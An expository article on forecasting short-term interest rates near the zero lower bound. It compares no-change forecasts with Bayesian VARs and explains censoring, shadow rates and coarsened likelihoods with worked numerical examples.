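# Forecasting short-term interest rates at the zero lower bound: near-random-walk predictions against richer models

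## Policy rates near zero, the random-walk forecast and Bayesian VARs

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank steers to influence spending, employment and inflation. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the central bank's governors and regional presidents, has eight regular meetings a year and sets a target range for the rate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economy at a Glance*, the Fed keeps the rate in that range mainly by changing the interest it pays on banks' reserves and on its own overnight borrowing in the money market.

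Economists forecast the policy rate for its own sake and because it feeds into their forecasts of other variables. They usually use linear models estimated on past data. Between December 2008 and March 2022 the federal funds rate spent nine of thirteen years near zero, and in *Forecasting with Shadow-Rate VARs*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021) judge linear models that ignore the zero lower bound "inept" in such conditions. The simplest alternative is the random-walk forecast, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. Economists disagree about whether richer models can beat it.

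### Why interest rates have a floor

Interest rates have a floor because savers can hold cash. A banknote pays no interest, so a saver who can keep banknotes at no cost has no reason to lend at a rate below zero. John Hicks made this argument in 1937, in a sentence that the Richmond Fed's *Subzero Interest* reprints. But large sums of cash cost money to store, move and insure, and savers will accept a slightly negative rate to avoid that cost. Money and Banking's *Negative nominal interest rates* (2019) therefore uses "zero lower bound" for the floor in a world without such costs and "effective lower bound" for the actual floor, whose exact level nobody knows. The Swiss National Bank cut its rate to −0.75 percent, the European Central Bank and the Swedish Riksbank went to −0.50 percent, and the Bank of Japan went to −0.10 percent. Carriero and colleagues infer from these rates that the floor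 may lie a little below zero.

The Federal Reserve never set a negative policy rate. Its target range was 0 to 0.25 percent from 16 December 2008 to 17 December 2015, and again from 16 March 2020 to 17 March 2022, according to the table of rate changes in its *Open Market Operations*. The first rise after such a period is called lift-off. Carriero and colleagues, like several other groups working on US data, set the bound at 0.25 percent, the top of that range. The US target has since moved well above the bound and was 3.75 to 4 percent in late October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The Swiss National Bank, by contrast, left its policy rate at 0 percent in its *Monetary policy assessment of 24 September 2026* (2026).

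In *On the Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Zero Lower Bound Constraint*, Debortoli, Galí and Gambetti (2020) write the policy rate as the larger of zero and a weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 on last quarter's rate and 0.3 on a target that rises with inflation and output growth. While the average is above zero, every piece of economic news moves the rate a little. Below that, the rate is zero whether the average is −0.5 or −3, so the recorded series doesn't reflect news that would otherwise have moved it.

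### The random-walk forecast

A random walk is a series whose next value equals its current value plus a step that averages zero and that nobody can predict:

$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The best forecast of a random walk is its latest value, at every horizon, so there are no parameters to estimate. If the federal funds rate is 0.10 percent today, the forecast is 0.10 percent for both next month and next year. The random-walk forecast is also called the naïve, persistence or no-change forecast. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), it is the best forecast in theory only if the series has no predictable structure beyond the random walk itself.

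Over its whole history, the federal funds rate fails that condition. From June 2004 to June 2006 the Fed raised its target by a quarter point seventeen times in a row. The no-change forecast was too low each time, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have done better. Near zero, by contrast, the target range stayed the same for seven years after December 2008, so a no-change forecast from one meeting to the next was exactly right until the Fed raised rates again.

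Although the rate is not really a random walk, the no-change forecast is a useful benchmark, mostly because interest rates are so persistent. Almost any model that contains last month's rate will follow the series closely and look good on a chart. Only a comparison with the no-change forecast shows whether the rest of the model adds anything. *Forecasting* (2020) points out that meteorologists are scored the same way, by how much they improve on predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) calls the no-change forecast "the standard yardstick" in research on bond yields. It is also hard to beat, and on series that behave like random walks, more complex methods often improve on it by only a few percent.

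At the zero lower bound, a random walk can produce a good point forecast (a single number) but a poor density forecast (a probability distribution over future values). Carriero and colleagues observe that when the rate is at the floor and the steps follow a bell curve, the point forecast is also at the floor, which is fine, but half of the probability lies below it, where the rate cannot go.

### Vector autoregressions and the Minnesota prior

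The standard richer model is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts several variables at once from their own and each other's recent past. Huber and Marcellino (2023), in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs*, use a small one with three monthly series: the unemployment rate $u$, inflation $\pi$ and the federal funds rate $i$. It has 13 lags, meaning that the values of the past thirteen months enter every equation. The one for the funds rate is

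$$i_t = a + \sum_{j=1}^{13}\left(b_j u_{t-j} + c_j \pi_{t-j} + d_j i_{t-j}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

The unemployment and inflation equations have the same terms on the right-hand side but different coefficients. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster computes next month's values, feeds them back in as if they had happened, and repeats the step eleven times. Small errors in the coefficients compound with each step.

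With three variables and thirteen lags, each equation has 39 slopes and an intercept. The three equations together have 120 coefficients, plus six numbers that describe the size and correlation of the errors. Huber and Marcellino's largest model has fifteen variables, which makes 196 coefficients per equation and 2,940 in total. Their first estimation sample runs from January 1974 to June 2001, or 330 months, and the first thirteen are used only to fill the lags. Least squares, the textbook method, can still estimate the coefficients. But neighbouring months of a persistent series are nearly identical, so the method has little basis for separating the effects of the thirteen lags. It ends up fitting chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting and makes forecasts worse.

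Bayesian estimation deals with the problem by adding information from outside the sample. The prior is a probability distribution over the coefficients that the forecaster writes down before looking at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given values of the coefficients. Multiplying them gives, up to a constant, the posterior, the distribution that combines both sources:

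$$p(\text{coefficients} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{coefficients}) \times p(\text{coefficients})$$

With one coefficient and normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, each weighted by one over its variance. If least squares gives 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05, that estimate has a weight of 400. A prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.10 has a weight of 100, so the posterior mean is 0.92. Tightening the prior to a standard deviation of 0.025 raises its weight to 1,600 and the posterior mean to 0.98. Reducing the weight of the data instead, as Huber and Marcellino propose, would also move the estimate towards 1.

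The usual prior for a VAR, the Minnesota prior, is centred on the random walk. In each equation it centres the coefficient on the variable's own first lag on one and every other coefficient on zero. In the funds-rate equation that means $d_1 = 1$, so if the data carried no weight, the VAR's point forecast would be the random-walk forecast. A single number, usually written $\lambda$, sets the tightness of the prior. In the common form, the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on a variable's own lag $j$ is $\lambda/j$, so the prior constrains distant lags more than recent ones. As $\lambda$ increases, the estimated coefficients move from the random-walk values towards the least-squares estimates. Huber and Marcellino choose $\lambda$ from the data by maximising the probability of the observed sample, averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients. They also add two looser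 priors of the same family that favour persistent behaviour.

The random walk is a sensible centre for the prior, though it does not fully fit the data. For a simulation, Huber and Marcellino estimated a two-lag version of the three-variable VAR by least squares. In every equation, the coefficients on the variable's own two lags add up to between 0.89 and 0.99, close to the prior's sum of one. But in two of the three equations, the first coefficient is roughly 1.5 or 1.6 and the second is about −0.6, so a rise this month makes a further rise next month more likely. A very tight prior would suppress this momentum.

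### How forecasters keep score

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging, which gives large misses more weight. Near the zero bound, the choice between them can determine which forecast ranks first. For example, over four one-year-ahead forecasts, a no-change forecast might be exactly right three times and then miss lift-off by 2 percentage points, while a richer model is off by 0.6 points every time. The no-change forecast would have a lower MAE (0.5 against 0.6) but a much higher MSE (1.0 against 0.36).

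Papers mostly report such scores as ratios to a benchmark, with a ratio below one meaning that the model did better. With the no-change forecast as the benchmark, the richer model's relative MAE in this example is 1.2 and its relative MSE is 0.36. How informative a ratio is depends on the benchmark, because a model can beat a weak one and still be less accurate than the random walk. If the model has an MAE of 0.5, the weak benchmark 1.0 and the random walk 0.4, the model's relative MAE is 0.5 against the weak benchmark but 1.25 against the random walk. This matters when reading Huber and Marcellino, who use their fifteen-variable Bayesian VAR as the benchmark.

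Density forecasts need other scores. The log predictive likelihood is the logarithm of the predicted density at the value that actually occurred, so higher is better. Huber and Marcellino report it as a difference from the benchmark, with numbers above zero in the model's favour. They also note that it depends on the spread of the forecast as well as its centre, whereas the MAE depends on the centre alone. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that jumps from zero to one at the outcome $y$:

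$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Two bell-shaped forecasts can illustrate how the two density scores work. Both are centred on 0.10 percent, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points and the wide one 0.5. The rate then either stays at 0.10 percent or rises to 0.60 percent.

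| Forecast | Log score, rate stays at 0.10 | CRPS, rate stays at 0.10 | Log score, rate rises to 0.60 | CRPS, rate rises to 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 1.38 | 0.02 | −11.12 | 0.44 |
| Wide | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.73 | 0.30 |

Both scores favour the narrow forecast when the rate doesn't change and the wide one when it rises, but the log score is far more sensitive to the rise. The narrow forecast beats the wide one by 1.6 log points in each month without a change and trails it by more than 10 in the month of the rise, so it needs six or seven unchanged months to make up for one rise, compared with two on the CRPS.

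A difference in average scores might be due to chance, and the Diebold–Mariano test is the usual check. For each period, the forecaster subtracts the random walk's loss, such as its squared error, from the model's loss. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error, so a negative value means the model had the lower average loss. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. One-year-ahead forecasts made every month overlap, so their errors are correlated and the standard error has to account for this.

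In the four-forecast example, the statistic is −0.64 for squared errors and +0.2 for absolute errors. Neither is close to significant, since a sample with a single lift-off can hardly show which forecast is more accurate. The test can give a clear answer with more data. In *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals*, a linear model of bond yields was significantly less accurate than the random walk at three months' maturity and at every maturity from two years up, under all ten specifications of the test. At six months and one year, the two were indistinguishable in accuracy.

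### Trust the prior, model the bound, or look elsewhere

Economists have responded to the years of near-zero rates in three ways. The first, taken by Huber and Marcellino, is to keep the linear VAR but give the data less weight relative to the prior, because the model is wrong in ways nobody can fully list. They attribute their gains in forecasting the funds rate to predictions that stay close to the random walk.

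Another response is to model the bound. Carriero and colleagues build it into the VAR through a shadow rate, an unobserved rate that can fall below the bound when the actual rate cannot. On this view, a random walk near zero gives the right point forecast but doesn't explain why the rate is stuck or what would free it, and as a result it wrongly places half of its forecast density below the bound.

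The remaining option is to use economic theory or other people's expectations. Term-structure models, for example, require that yields on bonds of different maturities allow no riskless profit, which ties the short rate to the bond market's expectations of it. Carriero and colleagues deliberately omit such restrictions, arguing that imposing them may help little even when they are true, and that omitting them avoids the risk of imposing false ones. Forecasters can also infer expectations directly from market prices. The FRBSF Economic Letter *The Zero Lower Bound Remains a Medium-Term Risk* (2025) used interest-rate derivatives to estimate how likely traders thought a return to the bound was. The risk looked slim for the next few years but significant further out, and Bloomberg Law's *Fed Study Finds 9% Chance of Rates Hitting Zero in Medium Term* (2025) reports the 9 percent figure for a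 seven-year horizon. A no-change forecast made on the same day, with the federal funds rate above 4 percent, would not have shown that risk.

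## Why linear models forecast badly when the rate is stuck near zero

Economists largely agree about the source of the problem but disagree about how to fix it. Huber and Marcellino consider the interest-rate equation of a standard Bayesian VAR substantially wrong after the financial crisis and during the Covid-19 pandemic. They think this is probably because of unconventional policy, such as the bond purchases the Fed turned to when it could no longer cut rates. Carriero and colleagues blame equations that leave out the lower bound. Five separate problems underlie these criticisms, and they don't all push the forecast in the same direction.

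### The pull towards an old average

A linear model of a stable series has a long-run average built into it, and its forecasts drift back to that average. Take a monthly autoregression (a VAR with a single variable) in which the rate averages 5 percent and 97 percent of any gap survives into the next month:

$$i_{t+1} = 5 + 0.97\,(i_t - 5) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If the rate is 0.10 percent today, the gap is −4.9 points and the forecast for $h$ months ahead is $5 - 4.9 \times 0.97^h$. That gives about 0.25 percent after one month, 0.53 percent after three and 1.60 percent after twelve. Suppose the Fed leaves the rate at 0.10 percent. The no-change forecast is exactly right, while the autoregression is 1.5 points too high at one year. A month later, the forecaster starts again from 0.10 percent and repeats the error. Even a coefficient of 0.99 would give a one-year forecast of 0.66 percent,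 because the rate is so far from its average that a small departure from the random walk's coefficient of one causes a large error.

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, analyse this kind of error in general. They consider an economy that tends to return to an equilibrium, and a forecaster who keeps using the old equilibrium after it has moved. The average one-month-ahead error equals the speed of adjustment times the size of the move, and it stays the same size in every later month. In the autoregression, the rate closes 3 percent of the gap to its average each month. If the true average has fallen from 5 to 0.10 percent, the rate will be below the forecast by an average of 0.03 × 4.9, or about 0.15 percentage points, every month.

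The no-change forecast adapts to a shift in the rate's average. If the rate starts at 5 percent when its average drops, the first no-change forecast is also 0.15 points too high on average, because the latest rate is not yet affected by the shift. But the error falls to 0.10 points after a year and 0.02 points after five, as the rate settles at its new level. Clements and Hendry derive the same pattern for a rule that repeats the latest change in a trending series; for a series without a trend, the equivalent is to repeat the latest level. The rule works because the economy produced the latest observation, which therefore already reflects every shift and every variable missing from the model, including those the forecaster doesn't know about.

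The no-change forecast is robust only to shifts that happen before it is made, so one made just before lift-off will miss it. Clements and Hendry concede that such a rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event" and hardly forecasts at all. The no-change forecast is also less accurate than the autoregression if the average stays at 5 percent, with a mean squared error 1.5 percent higher at one month and 18 percent higher at one year. At the bound, the rate behaves as if its average had permanently fallen, but once the Fed starts to raise it again, a forecaster needs a model with some upward pull.

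### Forecasts below the floor

A linear equation can also err in the other direction. One cause is momentum of the kind that appeared in Huber and Marcellino's estimates. An autoregression with the same 5 percent average and similar momentum might be

$$i_{t+1} = 0.15 + 1.57\,i_t - 0.60\,i_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Suppose the Fed cuts the rate from 1.60 to 0.10 percent within a month. The model then forecasts −0.65 percent for the next month and −0.94 percent for the one after, and its forecasts stay below zero for six months. A linear forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so nothing in the equation stops it at the floor. If the rate stays at 0.10 percent for a second month, the momentum disappears and the one-month forecast is 0.25 percent, the same as in the simpler model.

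Carriero and colleagues document a real case with a standard VAR. With data up to March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, its point forecast was well below the bound at every horizon, and it assigned substantial probability to very negative rates. By September the point forecast was close to the bound for the first several months, but a large part of the forecast distribution was still negative. The VAR includes many variables besides the funds rate, so momentum in the rate was probably only part of the reason.

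If a forecaster replaces negative rates with zero only after computing the whole forecast, the published rates are possible, but the negative values have already affected other predictions. A VAR uses its own predictions as inputs for later periods, so a predicted rate of −1 percent affects predicted unemployment and inflation, which then affect later predictions of the rate.

### Responses that no longer happen

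In normal times the Fed cuts the rate when the economy weakens and raises it when the economy recovers. The coefficients on unemployment and inflation in a VAR's rate equation capture this pattern. In the policy rule that Debortoli and colleagues use in their simulations, a one-point fall in inflation lowers the policy rate by 0.45 points in the same quarter, and by 1.5 points in the long run if inflation stays lower. When the rate is already at zero, the same fall has no effect on it, but a VAR with coefficients from before the crisis still forecasts a lower rate.

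Linear models make the opposite mistake when the economy improves. If a recovery raises the rate that economic conditions call for from −3 to −1.5 percent, the linear forecast rises by 1.5 percentage points, although the actual rate stays at zero. According to Carriero and colleagues, economic conditions and past behaviour implied a funds rate much lower than the Fed could set, so the economy could improve a good deal before the actual rate would need to move.

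The effect of a wrong slope on the forecast depends on the state of the economy. Clements and Hendry point out that a changed slope need not bias forecasts when the process has a mean of zero. Similarly, an error of 0.1 in the coefficient on unemployment does not affect the forecast when unemployment is at its average, provided the intercept is right for average conditions. If unemployment is 4 points above its average, the same error moves the forecast by 0.4 points. Central banks usually reach the bound in deep recessions, when such gaps are large.

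### Forecast distributions that are too wide

A standard VAR has one set of shock variances for the whole sample. Huber and Marcellino's sample starts in 1974, so it includes the years around 1980, when US interest rates were exceptionally volatile. Because variances average squared movements, a few volatile years can dominate the estimate. Suppose monthly shocks to the rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in five turbulent years and 0.2 in twenty-five calm ones. The pooled standard deviation would be 0.64 points, more than three times the figure for a calm year.

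With shocks of that size, a one-month forecast centred on 0.10 percent puts 44 percent of its probability below zero. The simple autoregression's one-year forecast is centred on 1.60 percent with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so the middle two-thirds of its distribution runs from about −0.3 to 3.5 percent. If the rate stays at 0.10 percent, such a forecast gets a worse density score every month because it is too wide, in addition to any penalty for its centre.

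Many recent VARs include stochastic volatility, which lets the shock variances change over time. The logarithm of each variance follows its own slow-moving process, so the distribution can narrow in quiet years. This helps, but the linear VAR of Carriero and colleagues already had stochastic volatility when it gave so much weight to negative rates in September 2020. Its bell-shaped shocks are symmetric, but when a rate is at the floor, almost all the risk is that it will rise. A variance that has shrunk during seven quiet years will also make lift-off look almost impossible.

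### Censoring and distorted estimates

The discussion so far has assumed coefficients estimated from a period when the rate moved freely. Adding years at the bound to the estimation sample distorts the coefficients themselves. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their models for every forecast on a growing sample that begins in April 1960. By the end of 2015, the rate had been at the bound in about one-eighth of the sample's months.

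The cause is censoring, which means that the data show a variable's true value only on one side of a threshold. With $b$ for the bound and $s_t$ for the shadow rate, the actual rate is

$$i_t = \max(b, s_t)$$

Suppose the shadow rate depends linearly on unemployment, inflation and its own past. These predictors imply a value $m$ for it, and a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $\sigma$ comes on top. The expected actual rate is then

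$$E[i_t] = b + (m-b)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m-b}{\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $z$. When $m$ rises by a small amount, the expected rate rises by only $\Phi(z)$ times as much. The predictors therefore have their full effect when the shadow rate is far above the bound, almost none when it is far below, and something in between when it is close. For a bound of zero and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 points, the numbers are:

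| Predicted shadow rate, % | Expected actual rate, % | Share of a small change in the predicted shadow rate that reaches the expected actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Least squares fits a straight line to the actual rate, but the expected actual rate follows a curve even when every relationship behind the shadow rate is linear. For example, if the shadow rate over seven months is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent, the actual rate is zero in the first three months and equals the shadow rate in the others. The line that best fits the actual rate has a slope of 0.71. It predicts −0.71 percent when the shadow rate is −2, 0.71 percent when it is 0 and 3.57 percent when it is 4. This slope is too steep for months at the bound, where the true slope is 0, and too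 flat for the other months, where it is 1.

Leaving out the months at the bound doesn't solve the problem. Mavroeidis (2021), in *Identification at the Zero Lower Bound*, warns that least squares is inconsistent with or without them, so its estimates stay wrong however long the sample is. He credits Hayashi and Koeda with the point about leaving months out. Doing so biases the estimates through selection. When the predictors imply a shadow rate of zero, only months with a positive shock have a rate above the bound, and with the same $\sigma$ of 0.5 the rate in those months averages 0.40 percent. When the predictors imply 2 percent, almost every month remains and the average is 2 percent. The slope between these two points is 0.80, but the true slope is 1.

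Simulations suggest that ignoring the floor affects estimates of the intercepts and of the shock variances and covariances more than estimates of the lag coefficients. In *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables*, Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data in which some series had a floor, some were counts and some could only be zero or one. They compared a model that allows for these limits with an ordinary Bayesian VAR that treats every series as continuous, using 500 data sets in each of 24 settings. With ten variables and 750 observations, their model's errors in the intercepts were about 30 percent as large as the ordinary VAR's. The figure was 33 to 49 percent for the shock variances and covariances, and 85 to 89 percent for the lag coefficients. With 100 observations, the two models estimated the lag coefficients about equally well. The floor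 was only one of three restrictions in these data, so the exact figures don't carry over to interest rates.

If the pattern carries over, the years at the bound distort the level of the system and the size of its shocks more than its dynamics. This still harms forecasts, because the intercepts help determine the average to which they return. The ordinary VAR did relatively worse with a longer sample, since more data reduces chance errors but not the error from using the wrong model. Even when Chan and colleagues set the ordinary VAR's negative forecasts of the censored series to zero before scoring them, their own model forecast these series better in most settings. The two models were equally accurate for the continuous series.

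In a VAR, the floor can affect other equations besides the one for the rate. Duffy, Mavroeidis and Wycherley (2022), in *Cointegration with Occasionally Binding Constraints*, study systems in which one series enters the equations differently above and below a threshold. If that series is the policy rate, unemployment and inflation may respond to it differently once it reaches the bound. Economists disagree about whether they did so in practice.

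### If the rest of the economy behaved as before

Debortoli and colleagues argue that the bound hardly affected the US economy between 2009 and 2015. In a standard model, output and inflation fluctuate more when the central bank cannot respond to shocks. They compared this period with the other years since 1984 and found little sign of such extra volatility. The standard deviation of output growth was 8 percent lower, and that of core consumer price inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about half as large. Growth in hours worked was 32 percent more volatile, but 26 percent less volatile once they excluded the recession of 2008–09. None of the increases was statistically significant. Before 1984, all their series were between 1.6 and 3.1 times as volatile.

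They then estimated a VAR whose coefficients could change over time and looked at how the economy responded to four kinds of shock. The responses, including that of the long-term interest rate, were much the same at the bound as before it. Their explanation is that bond purchases and promises about future policy may have moved long-term rates roughly as cuts in the short rate would have, although they say their evidence does not prove this. They restrict the claim to the United States in those years and say that the bound could have had a very different effect without such policies.

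The funds-rate equation can fail even if all of this is true. Debortoli and colleagues examined variables "other than the policy rate itself", and nobody disputes that the policy rate stopped moving. In the small model in Mavroeidis's paper, inflation responds to the actual rate above the bound and, through unconventional policy, to the shadow rate below it. If the two responses are equally strong, inflation behaves as though there were no bound. But the recorded policy rate is still the larger of zero and the shadow rate, so a linear equation for it is wrong.

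Forecasts from 2010 to 2017 fit this account. Carriero and colleagues found that their linear VAR predicted the funds rate far less accurately than their shadow-rate models did, but predicted most other variables about as well. They suggest that the VAR's forecasts of impossible negative rates may have helped it predict the other variables, by standing in for the support that the Fed was providing in other ways.

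Ikeda, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of unconventional monetary policy*, dispute the broader claim that the bound is irrelevant. They note that Debortoli and colleagues leave short-term rates out of their VAR, and argue that if the bound were irrelevant, the short rate should add nothing to a VAR that already contains the long-term rate. They tested this for the United States and Japan with different lags, samples and bond maturities, and rejected it every time. In their estimates, the effect of monetary policy on output and inflation within one quarter was more than 15 percent weaker at the bound in the United States and more than 50 percent weaker in Japan. Over one to two years, however, the effects were stronger than in normal times, except on US output. If they are right, a linear VAR's equations for output and inflation also change at the bound, although the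 results of Carriero and colleagues suggest that this reduced the accuracy of forecasts of those variables only slightly.

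## How giving the data less weight moves forecasts towards a random walk

Huber and Marcellino give the data less weight to guard against any flaw in the VAR, whether outliers, missing variables, changing volatility or the lower bound. With the Minnesota prior, this moves the forecasts towards no change. How far they move depends at least as much on how tight the prior is as on the learning rate, a number between zero and one that sets the weight of the data.

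### Data that are only approximately right

The method comes from *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2019), a paper on statistical models in general. Miller and Dunson treat the observed sample as a distorted copy of an idealised sample, the data that would have been observed if the model were exactly true. Ordinary Bayesian estimation assumes the two samples are identical, while their method assumes only that the two samples lie within some distance of each other.

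To measure the distance they use relative entropy. If the observed data come from a density $p_o$ and the model with coefficients $\theta$ has the density $p_\theta$, the relative entropy is

$$D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta) = \int p_o(y)\,\log\frac{p_o(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\,dy$$

The distance is zero if the model matches the distribution of the data, and large if the model gives a low probability to values that occur often. Nobody knows how large a distance to allow, so the allowed distance is given an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The probability that it exceeds $d$ is $e^{-\alpha d}$. A forecaster who expects little distortion chooses a large $\alpha$.

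In a large sample, the distance between the two samples approaches $D$, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\alpha D}$. The logarithm splits $D$ into two terms. One, the integral of $p_o \log p_o$, doesn't involve the coefficients and drops out. The other is minus the expected log-likelihood of a single observation, which the forecaster can estimate by averaging over the $T$ observed months. This gives

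$$e^{-\alpha D} \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \theta)\right) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \theta)^{\alpha/T}$$

which is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $\alpha/T$. When $T$ is far below $\alpha$, the allowed distortion is tiny compared with sampling noise, and the right power is close to one. Miller and Dunson connect the two cases with the learning rate

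$$\zeta_T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + T}$$

They prove that the approximation is good when $T$ is much larger or much smaller than $\alpha$. In a coin-tossing example where they could also compute the exact answer, the approximate and exact curves looked identical.

Another of their examples, closer to interest rates, used data generated from an autoregression with four lags plus a small sine wave that the model could not represent. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favoured far more than four lags, because the extra lags helped fit the wave. The coarsened posterior, with $\alpha = 250$, still favoured four. An ordinary likelihood treats every regularity in a long sample as information about the coefficients, even if it comes from a flaw in the model.

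Miller and Dunson designed the method for a small mismatch between the model and the data. A policy rate that stops responding to the economy for seven years is a large mismatch, so the theory offers less support for using the method at the bound than for handling, say, occasional outliers.

### How 330 months come to count as 23

In their 2023 paper, Huber and Marcellino raise the likelihood of the whole VAR to the power $\zeta_T$. They use a conjugate prior, meaning one that gives a posterior of the same mathematical form, so they can compute the posterior without simulation. Let $X$ be the matrix of lagged values, $\hat{A}$ the least-squares coefficients, $A_0$ the prior mean and $V$ the prior covariance matrix. The posterior mean is

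$$\bar{A} = \left(\zeta_T X'X + V^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\zeta_T X'X\,\hat{A} + V^{-1}A_0\right)$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate, with weight $\zeta_T X'X$, and the prior mean, with weight $V^{-1}$. A learning rate $\zeta_T$ of one gives the ordinary Bayesian VAR, and a learning rate of zero gives the prior.

Multiplying $X'X$ by $\zeta_T$ has the same effect on the average as shortening the sample from $T$ months to $\zeta_T T$. The smallest $\alpha$ that Huber and Marcellino try is 25. With their first sample of 330 months, the learning rate $\zeta_T$ is then 25/355, or 0.07, and the 330 months count as about 23. That is too few observations to determine the 40 coefficients in each equation of the three-variable VAR, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

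| $\alpha$ | Learning rate, 330 months | Effective months | Learning rate, 571 months | Effective months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.07 | 23 | 0.04 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 77 | 0.15 | 85 |
| 250 | 0.43 | 142 | 0.30 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 248 | 0.64 | 363 |

The 571 months run to July 2021, when the data end. With $\alpha = 25$, twenty more years of data would add less than one effective month, because the effective number of months, $\zeta_T T$, approaches $\alpha$ as the sample grows and never exceeds it. Miller and Dunson suggest setting $\alpha$ to $N$ to protect against distortions that would take at least $N$ observations to detect. By that rule, an $\alpha$ of 25 suits a VAR wrong enough for its errors to be detectable with about two years of monthly data.

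The autoregression in the previous section has a least-squares coefficient of 0.97, an average of 5 percent and a current rate of 0.10 percent. If, at a learning rate of one, the data get 95 percent of the weight and a prior centred on 1 gets the rest, the coefficient is 0.9715 and the twelve-month forecast is 1.54 percent. Lowering the learning rate to 0.07 cuts the ratio of the data's weight to the prior's from 19 to about 1.3, so the data get 57 percent of the weight. The coefficient then rises to 0.983 and the forecast falls to 1.02 percent, assuming the prior on the intercept is loose enough to keep the average at 5 percent. This forecast is still 0.9 percentage points too high if the Fed leaves the rate at 0.10 percent.

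Getting the forecast down to 0.20 percent would require cutting the data's weight to about 6 percent. With this prior, that takes a learning rate of 0.003, at which 330 months count as one. The other way to get there is to start from a tighter prior:

| Weight of the data at a learning rate of 1 | Twelve-month forecast, % | Weight of the data at 0.07 | Twelve-month forecast, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
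| 95% | 1.54 | 57% | 1.02 |
| 80% | 1.34 | 22% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 7% | 0.21 |

Lowering the learning rate therefore produces forecasts close to a random walk only if the prior is already fairly tight or the rate is made extremely low.

The learning rate is also the same for every month, so a month in 1980 gets as little weight as one in 2010, and the least-squares estimate in the average doesn't change. Coarsening therefore doesn't move the model towards recent experience or add information about the bound. Huber and Marcellino acknowledge that a constant $\alpha$ may be a shortcoming, since models may be more wrong in recessions than in calm years, but letting it vary would make estimation much more complicated.

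### Why the prior tightens as well

The calculation above holds the prior fixed, but Huber and Marcellino choose its tightness $\lambda$ separately for each $\alpha$. They maximise the coarsened marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood raised to a power below one (tempered) and then averaged over the prior. Tempering flattens the likelihood, so the data provide weaker evidence against the random walk, and a tight prior fits them almost as well as a loose one.

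With a single coefficient and a known error variance, the best prior variance has a simple formula. If the least-squares estimate differs from the prior mean by $\delta$ and has a standard error of $s$, it is

$$\lambda^2 = \max\left(0,\; \delta^2 - \frac{s^2}{\zeta}\right)$$

In the example, $\delta$ is −0.03 and its standard error is 0.0067. At a learning rate of one, the prior standard deviation is 0.029 and the data carry 95 percent of the weight, as before. At a learning rate of 0.07, the prior standard deviation falls to 0.016 and the data carry 29 percent of the weight. If the prior standard deviation had stayed at 0.029, they would carry 57 percent. The twelve-month forecast is therefore 0.59 percent instead of 1.02. At any learning rate below 0.05, the best prior variance is zero and the forecast is exactly the random walk.

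A standard error of 0.0067 is somewhat low, since the usual large-sample formula gives about 0.013 for an autoregression like this one with 330 months of data. With a standard error of 0.013, the prior collapses onto the random walk at any learning rate below 0.20, which includes every $\alpha$ up to about 80.

In the VAR, one $\lambda$ controls the prior on all the slopes, and the two looser priors that Huber and Marcellino add tighten in proportion to it. The point at which the prior collapses depends on more than one coefficient, and the prior may never collapse completely. Still, a threshold of this kind would fit one of their results. In the three-variable model, the accuracy of the funds-rate forecasts hardly changes as $\alpha$ goes from 25 to 125, then worsens abruptly at 150. If this explanation is right, a modest change in the learning rate can change the forecast a lot, mostly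 through the prior.

### One learning rate per equation

Using a single learning rate assumes that the unemployment equation is just as wrong as the interest-rate equation. In a 2025 version of the paper, which Huber and Marcellino wrote with Tobias Scheckel, each equation has its own learning rate.

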